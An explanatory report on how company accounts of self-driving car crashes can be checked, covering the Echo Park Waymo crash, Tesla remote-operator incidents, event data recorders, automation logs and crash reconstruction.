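# Whether a Company's Account of a Self-Driving Car Crash Can Be Believed: Records, Disclosure and Public Trust

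## What is disputed after a self-driving car crashes?

A self-driving car has software that can do some or all of the driving. After an ordinary crash, police and insurers work from the damage, the witnesses and what the drivers tell them. When one of the vehicles could drive itself, they also have to find out who or what was driving it, and the company that built or runs the car usually holds the best evidence. That company could lose money or permits depending on the answer. Its account may be true, but outsiders often have little evidence to check it against.

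### The Echo Park crash

On 25 January 2026, a van belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit several parked cars on Lilac Place, a narrow street in the Echo Park district of Los Angeles. *Video shows Waymo vehicle with driver onboard slam into parked cars* (Cota-Robles, 2026) describes home surveillance footage of the crash and quotes Salvador Donantonio, who was unloading groceries when he saw the van "coming straight, fast" and ran. Waymo told the local station ABC7 that the van carried no riders and was in "manual driving mode", driven by one of its "autonomous specialists", the employees who sit in the cars during tests. The company did not explain why the specialist lost control.

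Waymo also had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, under the agency's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13861* (2026), a copy of that filing, includes a step that the local coverage left out. According to Waymo, the van had moved right and stopped near the curb on its own because its software determined that there might be too little room to pass the vegetation on the left. The test driver then switched the van to manual by pressing the accelerator, steered left, sped up and struck the rear of a parked car. The driver kept accelerating, and the van went down the hill into three more parked vehicles.

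Carscoops' *Waymo's New "Ojaj" Robotaxi Crashed Into Parked Cars* reported that a human was "behind the wheel the entire time". Someone was in the driver's seat throughout, but by Waymo's own account to the regulator, the software was driving until the stop.

The footage let people outside Waymo see the van's path and the near miss. *Waymo Engineering Van Crashes Into Parked Cars on Narrow Echo Park Street*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that phone video showed deployed airbags and flat tires, and that a witness put the speed at up to 40 mph. In its federal report, Waymo gave the speed as 12 mph. Both figures could be right, since NHTSA collects the speed before the crash and, by Waymo's account, the driver kept accelerating after the first impact.

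A camera across the street could not show whether the van was in autonomous or manual mode. Even a clear view of a person in the driver's seat would not have settled this, because test drivers also sit there while the software drives. The public has only Waymo's account of the stop at the curb, the reason for it and the press of the pedal. Fox LA's *Video shows Waymo van crashing into parked cars* openly named Waymo as the source of its information and added that the circumstances were still under investigation.

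There are reasons to take Waymo's account seriously. The company gave the same narrative to the state on the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, which a Waymo compliance manager signed under penalty of perjury on 4 February. The account is specific, it blames a Waymo employee, and nothing in the published descriptions of the video conflicts with it. But both filings come from Waymo, so neither independently confirms the other, and a company that sells driving software would obviously rather blame an employee than its software. The state form also contains a small discrepancy, because Waymo entered six vehicles as involved but its narrative accounts for five at most. The details of the other vehicles might explain the difference, but they are blank in the public copy.

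Neither filing explains why the driver kept accelerating. A homeowner told the television station KTLA, in remarks that Carscoops repeated, that cars had crashed at the same spot before. That may mean the street is hard to drive, but it does not explain the acceleration.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

The term "self-driving" covers systems that differ widely in how much responsibility they leave to the person in the car. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver-assistance systems. At Level 1 the software either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both, but a person must watch the road throughout and, as the National Law Review puts it, "remain fully engaged in the driving task".

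SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system", or ADS, for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. A Level 3 system may still need a person in the car to take over. A Level 4 system does not, but it works only in certain places or conditions. Waymo describes the software in the Echo Park van as Level 4. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could.

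The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 matters most after a crash. At Level 2 and below, the person in the seat is the responsible driver even while the software steers. A company can therefore say, accurately, that "the driver was responsible" when its software steered the car into an obstacle. Product names add to the confusion. Tesla sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that requires constant human supervision. NHTSA also found that, under earlier versions of its order, some companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems (ADS, Level 3 and above), or ADS as Level 2 systems.

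### Three possible drivers

At any moment, the driver of a self-driving car is the software, a person in the vehicle or a remote operator. The person in the vehicle may be a customer or a company employee who is there to intervene, such as a test driver or safety monitor.

Companies insist on a distinction between two kinds of remote staff. A remote assistant answers questions from the software or suggests a route while the software keeps driving. A remote operator steers and accelerates the car from elsewhere. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on 2026 letters from seven companies, found that remote staff generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration, but Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

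Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five crashes of Tesla robotaxis with a remote operator driving. In Austin in July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward and drove it up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In Dallas in August 2026, another operator was easing a car out from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV when it touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is because a takeover that ends well produces no crash report. The useful figure would be crashes per takeover, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate it, as Electrek (2026) pointed out about an earlier crash in the series.

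That earlier crash happened in Houston in May 2026, and the filing does not make clear who was driving. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) reproduces Tesla's account, in which a remote assistance operator was helping the car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump. Tesla listed the automation as "Verified Engaged" and the operator as "Remote". NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the guide to the federal data, defines "Remote" to include anyone outside the vehicle who can provide "remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance", so the entry fits a person with a joystick and a person giving advice equally well. Electrek took it as an admission that a person elsewhere was driving. Tesla's statement that the operator "continued to recover the vehicle" suggests that the operator was driving but does not establish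 it.

Whether a system counts as "engaged" also depends on the period considered. Under the definitions in that guide, a company reports the most advanced system that was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. In Echo Park, the van pulled out from a stop at the curb and hit a parked car, which seems to have taken only seconds, yet Waymo's entry is "Verified Not Engaged". There may be a good reason for this, since the guide covers reports that NHTSA received up to May 2025, and a revised order took effect that June. But Waymo's narrative doesn't give the time between the pressing of the pedal and the first impact, so a reader can't tell whether the software was off for the full 30 seconds or only when the van hit the car.

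### Four kinds of claim

After a crash, a company may make claims about who was driving and about what the vehicle did, such as where it stopped, how fast it went, what it hit and whether it braked. Outsiders can most easily check what the vehicle did, because evidence from street cameras and damaged cars exists whether or not the company cooperates. Who was driving is hardest for them to check, because that depends on what the car's own recorders stored.

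A company may also argue that a human driver would have done no better. In January 2026, Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (Fortune, 2026). Video and sensor data can establish when the car braked, but not what a human driver would have done. Comparing the two requires assumptions about the human driver's attention, speed and reaction time, and the result depends on those assumptions.

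The claim that a company's whole fleet is safe is also disputed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars in four cities with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Fortune relayed an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate was based on about 800,000 miles and roughly 14 crashes, including one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph and another in which a car backed into an object at 2 mph. Many human drivers would never report crashes that minor, so including them can distort the comparison.

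A company cannot answer questions about a particular crash by citing its fleet's crash rate, even if that rate is accurate. If Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than people do, they still crash about a third as often, and the software may be to blame for any one of those crashes.

The claims do depend on each other in one way, because the answer to "who was driving?" determines which crashes enter the fleet figures. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA, all with an ADS engaged in the 30 seconds beforehand. A count like this leaves out any crash that a company files as "not engaged". If companies routinely filed handovers that way, the software's record would look better than it is.

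### Control, cause and fault

Control means who or what was operating the steering and pedals at a given moment. Cause is broader and includes everything that contributed to the crash, so a crash can have several causes. Legal fault depends on whether someone failed in a legal duty. People often treat a claim about one of these as if it settled another, and company statements make that mistake easy to make.

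A self-driving car's software can be driving during a crash without being at fault. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into the back of a self-driving Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely, according to Metzger (2026) in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. That decision did not require the car's logs. In other cases, it is clear whether the software was driving but not who was at fault. In May 2024, a car hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway at about 1 a.m. Waymo reported that its software was driving and that the other car was doing about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone. The highway patrol believed speed was a factor, but authorities could not say which vehicle was at fault, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous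 mode from behind*.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a driver takes over from the software shortbefore a crash. In New Orleans in September 2026, a Waymo in autonomous mode was driving down a street narrowed by debris and parked cars. It moved left, the test driver took over and continued towards the curb, and the car hit a traffic cone and a fire hydrant. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's conclusion that the automated driving system (ADS) was not engaged at the time of the impact. That conclusion can be accurate and still leave out whether the software had put the car in a position where the driver felt obliged to take over. A person can also contribute to an error without touching the controls. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo, while driving itself, illegally passed a school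 bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

In the Echo Park crash, "manual mode" answers the question of who controlled the car at the moment of impact, but it doesn't explain the cause. It protects the reputation of Waymo's software but doesn't clear the company, because the driver was a Waymo employee and employers are generally legally liable for the negligence of employees on the job.

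### Who has to be convinced

The same account goes to several audiences, which need different amounts of proof. To make an arrest, a police officer generally needs probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke the law. Officers often decide on a traffic ticket at the scene. Police can also ask the company for evidence. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* describes how Los Angeles police obtained a passing Waymo's video of a hit-and-run by a human driver. Waymo's Echo Park report lists the same department as the investigating agency.

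Regulators can start investigating with much less evidence. In 2026 NHTSA moved an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving to a more intensive stage because the available incident data "raise concerns" about how the system copes with glare and other poor visibility. Such concerns are enough to continue an investigation, but to force a recall the agency has to establish a safety defect, which takes much more evidence.

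In a civil suit for damages, the injured person normally has to show that their version is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the record of who was driving is unclear, a prosecution can therefore fail even though the company is still liable for damages over the same crash.

The public has no set standard of proof for deciding what happened in a crash, and it rarely waits for the findings of those who do. According to Waymo's federal report, early on 26 July 2026 a car struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo that was driving itself. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises that report. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gave the same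 sequence and attributed it to Waymo. The next day, while police were still investigating, the local news site MyNewsLA ran its story under the headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026).

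## What do a car's records contain, and what can each one show?

Police, regulators, courts and the public can check a company's account only against what the car, the company's servers or someone's camera recorded. A self-driving car may carry several recorders with different purposes. The event data recorder is the easiest for outsiders to read, but it dates from a time when every car had a human driver.

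### The event data recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of speed, pedal, belt and impact data around a crash. US law does not require one, and the federal rule on EDRs, 49 CFR Part 563, applies only to light vehicles whose manufacturers choose to install one. Still, NHTSA's notice revising the recording requirements, *Event Data Recorders* (2024), estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds have an EDR that meets the rule.

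While the car is moving, the event data recorder (EDR) keeps overwriting a short buffer in temporary memory. It saves the data permanently if a crash changes the car's forward speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. The same threshold applies to sideways changes in speed, if the EDR records them. The EDR also saves the data if the crash sets off an airbag or any other restraint that cannot be reset.

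Many disputed crashes fall below that threshold. The Tesla robotaxi that touched an SUV in Dallas at 0.4 mph could not have lost 5 mph. The threshold is a more serious problem when a car hits a pedestrian, because a person is too light to slow a car by much. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram person at 30 mph and carries the person along, conservation of momentum means the car slows by 30 × 80/2,080, or a little over 1 mph. A car could therefore kill someone without its EDR saving any data. Some commenters on the 2024 rule asked NHTSA to change the trigger for this reason, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle regulations, describes a proposal to add collisions with pedestrians and cyclists to the UN's equivalent rule.

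Part 563 lists 15 items that every EDR must store. Three describe the driving before the crash: the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brake was on. The rest cover the force of the impact, the driver's seat belt, the front airbags, the number of impacts and the time between them, and record-keeping details such as whether the file is complete. Manufacturers may leave out the steering angle, the engine speed and the activity of the antilock brakes, but an EDR that saves any of these must use the federal format.

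Most cars now on the road follow the original timing requirements, under which the EDR samples speed, accelerator and brake twice a second for five seconds, giving 11 readings of each. At 30 mph, a car travels about 22 feet between readings. The timing is also imprecise, so a reading labelled "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself.

The 15 items don't include the date or time of day. The EDR counts ignition cycles instead, so an investigator can tell how many times someone has started the car since the crash but needs another source to learn when the crash happened. The UN's rule is similar. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment that would exclude the date, time, location and the identity of the vehicle and its user from the rule's scope.

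After an airbag fires, the event data recorder (EDR) must lock the record so that later events cannot overwrite it. This requirement doesn't cover milder crashes. In a crash with several impacts, the EDR has to save only two of them. Waymo says the van in Echo Park hit one parked vehicle and then three more, so a recorder that met only the federal minimum could have missed half the impacts.

The EDR's main advantage is that outsiders can read it. Manufacturers must make a download tool commercially available, and downloading leaves the original data intact. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner, and other people may retrieve them only in specific circumstances. A private owner can therefore have the EDR read without asking the manufacturer, but a company that owns its robotaxis also owns their EDR data.

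### From five seconds to twenty

In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to find out how many seconds of data an investigator needs. Researchers at Virginia Tech, working for the agency, found that five seconds of data from event data recorders (EDRs) missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long drivers' actions before a crash last, and found that 20 seconds would cover 90% of cases. Excluding intersections, 12.3 seconds would be enough.

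NHTSA's December 2024 amendment raised the recording period for event data recorders (EDRs) from five seconds to 20 and the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. The change covers speed, accelerator and brake data, as well as steering, engine speed, antilock braking and stability control if the EDR records them. A driver can press and release the brake in less than half a second, so an older EDR could miss it between readings. NHTSA also expects the change to help identify drivers who pressed the wrong pedal, which could be useful in a crash like the one in Echo Park, where nobody has explained why the driver kept accelerating.

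The industry objected that longer recordings were unnecessary and costly. General Motors said the eight seconds its newest EDRs already recorded were more than enough. SAE International's recorder committee argued that the extra time would almost always show normal driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major crashes, considered the longer recording practical but said that crashes involving driver assistance would also require more kinds of data. NHTSA replied that new kinds of data were outside the scope of this rule.

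The amendment was due to apply to vehicles built from 1 September 2027, but the agency postponed it in May 2026. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a quarter of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from the same date in 2029, three quarters in 2030 and all in 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and vehicles that are altered or built in stages have until 2033. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay, arguing that the amendment requires only minor software updates and a little extra memory. So for several years, investigators will find five seconds of data in many new cars and 20 seconds in others.

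### Why pedals do not identify the driver

Even 20 seconds of EDR data may not show whether automation was on, because Part 563 does not list that as a data element. Manufacturers can record it voluntarily. If they don't, an investigator has to infer it from the pedal and steering data.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Event Data Recorders* (2013) defines "engine throttle" as the acceleration the driver requests, measured at the pedal. If that reading is zero while the car speeds up on a level road, something other than the driver's foot is responsible. It could be an automated driving system or ordinary cruise control, and the reading would be the same for both. A pressed accelerator is ambiguous too, because in some cars a person can press it while the software keeps steering. The brake entry gives only "on" or "off", and SAE International pointed out to NHTSA that a driver may touch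 the pedal just to cancel cruise control. Steering data, if recorded, give the angle of the steering wheel, which may turn whether a person or the software is steering.

An EDR could still be used to check part of Waymo's account of Echo Park. If the van had an EDR, and if the deployed airbags in the phone video were the van's, there should be a locked record of its speed and pedal use. That record could show whether the van was going 12 mph before the first impact, as Waymo reported, or closer to the witness's 40 mph. It might not go back as far as the stop at the curb, and five or even 20 seconds of data could not cover the 30-second window in NHTSA's reporting rules.

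European EDRs hold more data. The UN's Regulation 160, which has applied to all new cars in Europe since July 2024, requires 23 items of pre-crash data. Several organisations urged NHTSA to follow the European Union in recording driver assistance. The parts supplier Bosch instead suggested leaving the EDR unchanged and recording the state of the automation in a separate device.

### A log of who had control

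The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs each change in control between the driver and the software. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, requires one in its Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These are Level 3 systems for roads that have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The lane keeping system may not switch on unless its DSSAD is working.

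The DSSAD must make an entry whenever one of these things happens:

- The system switches on.
- The system switches off, with the reason: the driver used the off control, or overrode the system by steering, or by accelerating or braking while holding the wheel.
- The system asks the driver to take over, with the reason. Possible reasons include a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one, a system failure, a driver who is unresponsive, absent or unbelted, or a driver who has touched a pedal or the turn signal.
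- The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it tries to bring the car to a safe stop.
- The system or the vehicle has a severe failure.
- The car detects a collision, or the EDR receives its trigger.
- A lane change starts, ends or is aborted, or the car deliberately starts or finishes crossing a lane marking. Most of these entries are necessary only if they fall shortly before a collision, an emergency or a similar event.

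The DSSAD's entries can resolve questions that pedal data leave open. Under Regulation 157, a driver who presses the accelerator without holding the wheel does not switch the system off. The car may speed up, but the system keeps steering and, if the press is firm enough, issues a request to take over. The system may also reduce or suppress the driver's input when it detects an imminent collision. An EDR might show a pressed pedal in both situations, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the driver had full control. The DSSAD would record the request to take over in the first case and the suppressed input in the second.

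Each entry in a car's data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. The software version must also be identifiable, which matters because an update may change how the car behaves. The clock may be wrong by up to a second, in which time a car at 130 km/h (81 mph) travels 36 metres. The record must still show the order of entries that have the same timestamp. A DSSAD can therefore show that a driver took over before the collision, but not whether the driver had half a second or a second and a half to react.

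The regulation sets no firm minimum for how long the data must last. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a note in the text, a UN working party was considering a figure of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The data must survive a standard crash test and a loss of power. The manufacturer must also protect them against manipulation, but the regulation doesn't specify how.

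Anyone with lawful access can read the DSSAD through the same diagnostic port that garages use. If the car also has an EDR under Regulation 160, they can retrieve both records together, including the DSSAD's entries for at least the last 30 seconds before the EDR's trigger. If nothing changed in those 30 seconds, the download includes the last time the system switched on or off since the car was started. An investigator would then have both the car's speed and the state of its automation. National law determines who has access. OICA, the international carmakers' association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that countries were setting different rules for retrieving the data, and that some wanted extra information such as location.

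A DSSAD of this kind records a short list of events, which does not show why the software braked or steered as it did. In *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*, Veitas and Delaere (2018) had hoped for a more ambitious recorder that would let investigators recover the exact situation after an event. Regulation 157 also does not cover city streets, where most of the robotaxi crashes described so far took place.

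In the United States, Part 563 does not require a DSSAD. During the 2026 rulemaking, an IEEE vehicle technology group urged NHTSA to adopt its DSSAD standard, calling the device a "Scientific Witness" that distinguishes human from machine operation. NHTSA lists that comment in the notice that postponed the longer EDR recordings.

### The 2026 global rules and China's standard

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs identifies the two parallel texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first is for countries where an authority approves each model before sale. Countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, can also use the second. If the United States votes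 for a global technical regulation, NHTSA has to begin a rulemaking on it.

The recorder described in the drafting documents would store much more than the one in Regulation 157. Under a 2026 working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the DSSAD would log when the automation switches on or off, when the car leaves the conditions its software can handle, and how the system responds when it cannot continue. Around a collision, it would also save continuous data on the car's motion and from its sensors. The expert group on recorders had already agreed in February on definitions for recording "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The group had not settled whether the storage should resist fire, or what EDR a car with an ADS should have when a DSSAD already records much of the same information.

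According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts also agreed to require images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the same interval in a May proposal for the global technical regulation, and the responsible working party adopted a revised version of that proposal later that month. Images would let outsiders see for themselves whether a pedestrian was visible or a lane was blocked, instead of relying on the software's description.

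The final text of Regulation 185 included changes to the data recording specifications, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July. They have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

China has a mandatory national standard of its own for the DSSAD, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

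### The software's own logs

Waymo said its car stopped in Echo Park because the software detected too little room to pass some vegetation. An EDR could not confirm that, and neither could a DSSAD that records only changes of control. The evidence would have to come from the automated driving system's own logs.

An ADS turns sensor readings into movement in several steps. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) divides the work into perception (detecting and classifying objects), localisation (working out where the car is), planning (choosing a path) and control (carrying it out). A company can log the output of each step, along with the raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with light.

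Comparing the records of each step can show where something went wrong. In the New Orleans crash, a test driver took over from a Waymo on a street narrowed by debris. If the debris was visible on camera but missing from the list of detected objects, perception failed. If it was on the list but the planned path ran through it, planning failed. If the path was clear but the steering command did not follow it, the problem was in control, and if the command was right but the wheels did not respond, the problem was mechanical. If the software did everything properly, the logs would support the company's account. They could also show what the software had planned to do next, which would help establish whether the driver needed to take over.

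A list of detected objects is only the software's interpretation of the scene. If the software missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian will not be on the list, and only the raw sensor data can reveal the omission. An investigator who receives the list without the camera and lidar recordings can see how the software reacted to what it detected, but not whether it missed something important.

Raw sensor data take up a lot of space. Alhabib and Yadav cite 20 to 40 megabytes a second for a car's cameras and 10 to 70 for its lidar, which together come to between 108 and 396 gigabytes an hour. A typical EDR record of a whole crash is 929 bytes, so one second of camera data is more than 20,000 times as large. Keeping everything from every trip would be expensive, so a company has to decide which data to save, at what level of detail and for how long.

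California's Vehicle Code requires self-driving cars approved for public use to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode, and it requires that data to be kept for three years. The rule would help less in a case like Echo Park, where Waymo says the van was in manual mode when it crashed.

These logs are the most informative record, but also the hardest for an outsider to use. No commercial tool exists for downloading them, as one does for the EDR. They are in the company's own formats, and reading them may require the company's software and engineers.

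### Telemetry, cabin video and remote operation

Telemetry is the part of a car's data that it sends to the company over a mobile connection. It may be a regular stream of basic facts, such as location, speed and driving mode, or a larger package that the car uploads after a crash. It can reach the company within minutes and survive a fire that destroys the car. But it contains only what the company programmed the car to send, and a weak signal or a broken antenna can interrupt it, so a missing upload does not prove that nothing happened. Telemetry may also have two timestamps, one from the car and one from the server that received it, and an investigator has to know which is which.

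Cabin video can show whether anyone was in the driver's seat, where they were looking and whether their hands were on the wheel. It is especially useful when a company blames a test driver or a customer for not paying attention. But hands on the wheel do not prove that a person was steering, because someone supervising the software may rest their hands there. In Echo Park, most of what mattered happened at the pedals, which a camera aimed at the driver's face would miss. The video is most useful alongside a log of the driving mode.

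Some cars monitor the driver without necessarily keeping video. Regulation 157 requires the system to assess whether the driver is attentive from the direction of their eyes or head, but the DSSAD needs to save only the resulting event, such as a request to take over because the driver was unavailable. If no video was kept, an investigator could not check the system's assessment against images of the driver.

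When a car has a remote operator, some of the evidence is in the car and some is at the operator's workstation. A useful log would include the video the operator saw, any advice or driving commands they sent, and when each command left the workstation and reached the car. These times matter because an operator may brake in time for what they see on screen, but the command may reach the car too late. In the Houston crash, in which a Tesla robotaxi hit a tree stump, such a log could show whether the remote worker was driving or only advising the software. Without the video, it might not show whether the operator could have seen the stump in the grass.

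### Evidence from outside the car

Footage from security cameras, dashcams and phones has an advantage over all of these records because the company does not control it. Video can show a car's path, as it did in Echo Park, and investigators can estimate the car's speed if they know the camera's frame rate and the distance between two landmarks. Home systems often record over old footage, so someone has to ask for it quickly.

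Besides video, a phone can provide usage records that may show whether a driver was texting, and location data from a passenger's phone may give the car's rough speed. Neither shows who was driving. Witnesses can describe what people in the car were doing, but their estimates of speed are less reliable than a measurement.

Another vehicle in the crash probably has an EDR too. If a robotaxi and a private car collide, the private car's EDR can show its own speed and braking and how hard the impact was, and the robotaxi company does not own that data. A parked car's EDR is less useful because it may be off. Passing self-driving cars may also record a crash. A Waymo filmed a hit-and-run in Los Angeles, and one company's car could also film a crash involving another company's car.

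The table sets out what each record can contribute. Some of them may not exist for a particular crash.

| Record | Question it can answer | Question it cannot answer alone | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | How fast was the car going, and were the pedals pressed? | Was automation on, unless the manufacturer added that entry? | The vehicle's owner; others need permission or legal authority |
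| DSSAD under Regulation 157 | Was automation on, and did the driver override it or switch it off? | Why did the software act as it did? | It is stored in the vehicle; national law governs access |
| ADS logs | What did the software detect, plan and command? | Would a human driver have avoided the crash? | The company that develops or runs the system |
| Telemetry | What did the car report to the company, and when? | What happened that the car did not upload? | The company |
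| Cabin video | Who was in the seat, and were they watching the road? | Was the person or the software steering? | Usually the company; sometimes the vehicle's owner |
| Remote-operation log | Did a remote worker send advice or driving commands? | Was the hazard visible, if the log has no video? | The company or its contractor |
| Security cameras, dashcams and phones | Where did the car go, and what did it hit? | Was the car in manual or autonomous mode? | Residents, businesses, witnesses or police |
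| Another vehicle's EDR | How fast was that vehicle going, and how hard was the impact? | Who was driving the self-driving car? | That vehicle's owner |

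## How do investigators establish who or what was driving?

An event data recorder (EDR) may not show whether automation was on, and a street camera cannot show who pressed the pedals. Investigators therefore combine the records into one timeline and then look for evidence that contradicts it.

### Reconstructing a crash

Investigators start by preserving the vehicle. They photograph it where it stopped, keep it switched off so that nothing overwrites its memory, and record everyone who handles it. They also have to move quickly to get evidence from other sources, such as neighbours' cameras, the phones of the people involved and any data the car sent to the company.

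Investigators then extract the data. Police generally need the owner's consent or a warrant, and a laboratory may first have to repair a recorder damaged by fire. Sometimes the records are missing. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes initially alleged to have involved the use of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. For 446, NHTSA studied onboard video, EDR data and vehicle logs in depth. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives. Where it had no video or logs, it based its confidence in each assessment on which records Tesla said existed. It classed 131 crashes as indeterminate. It excluded another 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or because Autopilot was not fully engaged, so the first report of who was driving can be wrong.

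The third step is to align the clocks. An EDR doesn't record the time of day, only how long before the crash trigger each reading was taken. The automation's log may use the car's clock, and a doorbell camera uses its own, which may be minutes off. Investigators align the records by finding an event that appears in two of them. The impact is usually best because it shows up as a jolt in the car's video, a spike in the EDR's acceleration data and a visible collision in the doorbell footage. A second shared event, such as the brake lights coming on, provides a check. If the impacts line up but the brake lights don't, one of the clocks is running at the wrong speed or someone has used the wrong frame rate for the video.

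With the clocks aligned, investigators can build a timeline that separates the software's commands from the person's inputs and the car's movements. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did this for a crash in San Antonio in February 2024, in which a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* reports that neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. The agency blamed the Ford driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, and named the system's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause. Because EDRs don't have to record what a Level 2 system was doing, the NTSB asked NHTSA in March 2026 to require them to record whether such a system was available and engaged, what alerts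 it gave and what faults it had.

Finally, investigators test the timeline against physical evidence, and it becomes more convincing if it matches. If the log contains hard braking, street video should show the brake lights on and the car slowing down. If the accelerator reading is 100%, they need to examine the pedal, because a floor mat can hold it down. They can also take an identical car to the scene to see whether the automation will switch on there.

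### What a one-second error does

Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph, or about 31 metres a second, hits a stopped truck. Its automation log records the software switching off at 14:00:10, and a camera records the impact at 14:00:12. The timestamps are two seconds apart, but if the two clocks differ by a second, the driver could have had either one second or three to respond.

The next table assumes that an attentive driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second.

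| Time between handover and impact | Distance to the truck at handover | Speed at impact if the driver responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 metres | 70 mph |
| 2 seconds | 63 metres | about 62 mph |
| 3 seconds | 94 metres | about 40 mph |

An attentive driver given three seconds could have reduced the energy of the impact by about two thirds, but one second would not have been enough to reach the brake. If the car hit the truck at a full 70 mph, a three-second gap would suggest an inattentive driver, while a one-second gap would suggest that the software had handed over too late for anyone to help. The log could support either conclusion, depending on which way the clock was wrong.

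When the handover and the impact are less than a second apart, a one-second timing error can reverse their order, making the software seem to have switched off after the crash when it switched off before. The European control log described earlier records the collision, so an investigator can align the log with footage from someone else's camera.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, near Houston, went straight through a junction where the road ended and crashed into a brick house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room.

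The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering food for DoorDash, survived with minor injuries. He told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, according to an affidavit that the Houston television station KPRC (2026) describes. Hospital and ambulance records include a similar account, in which the car was on "autopilot" and he was changing the music and looking at the navigation screen. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that the court records also include his statement that he "passed out".

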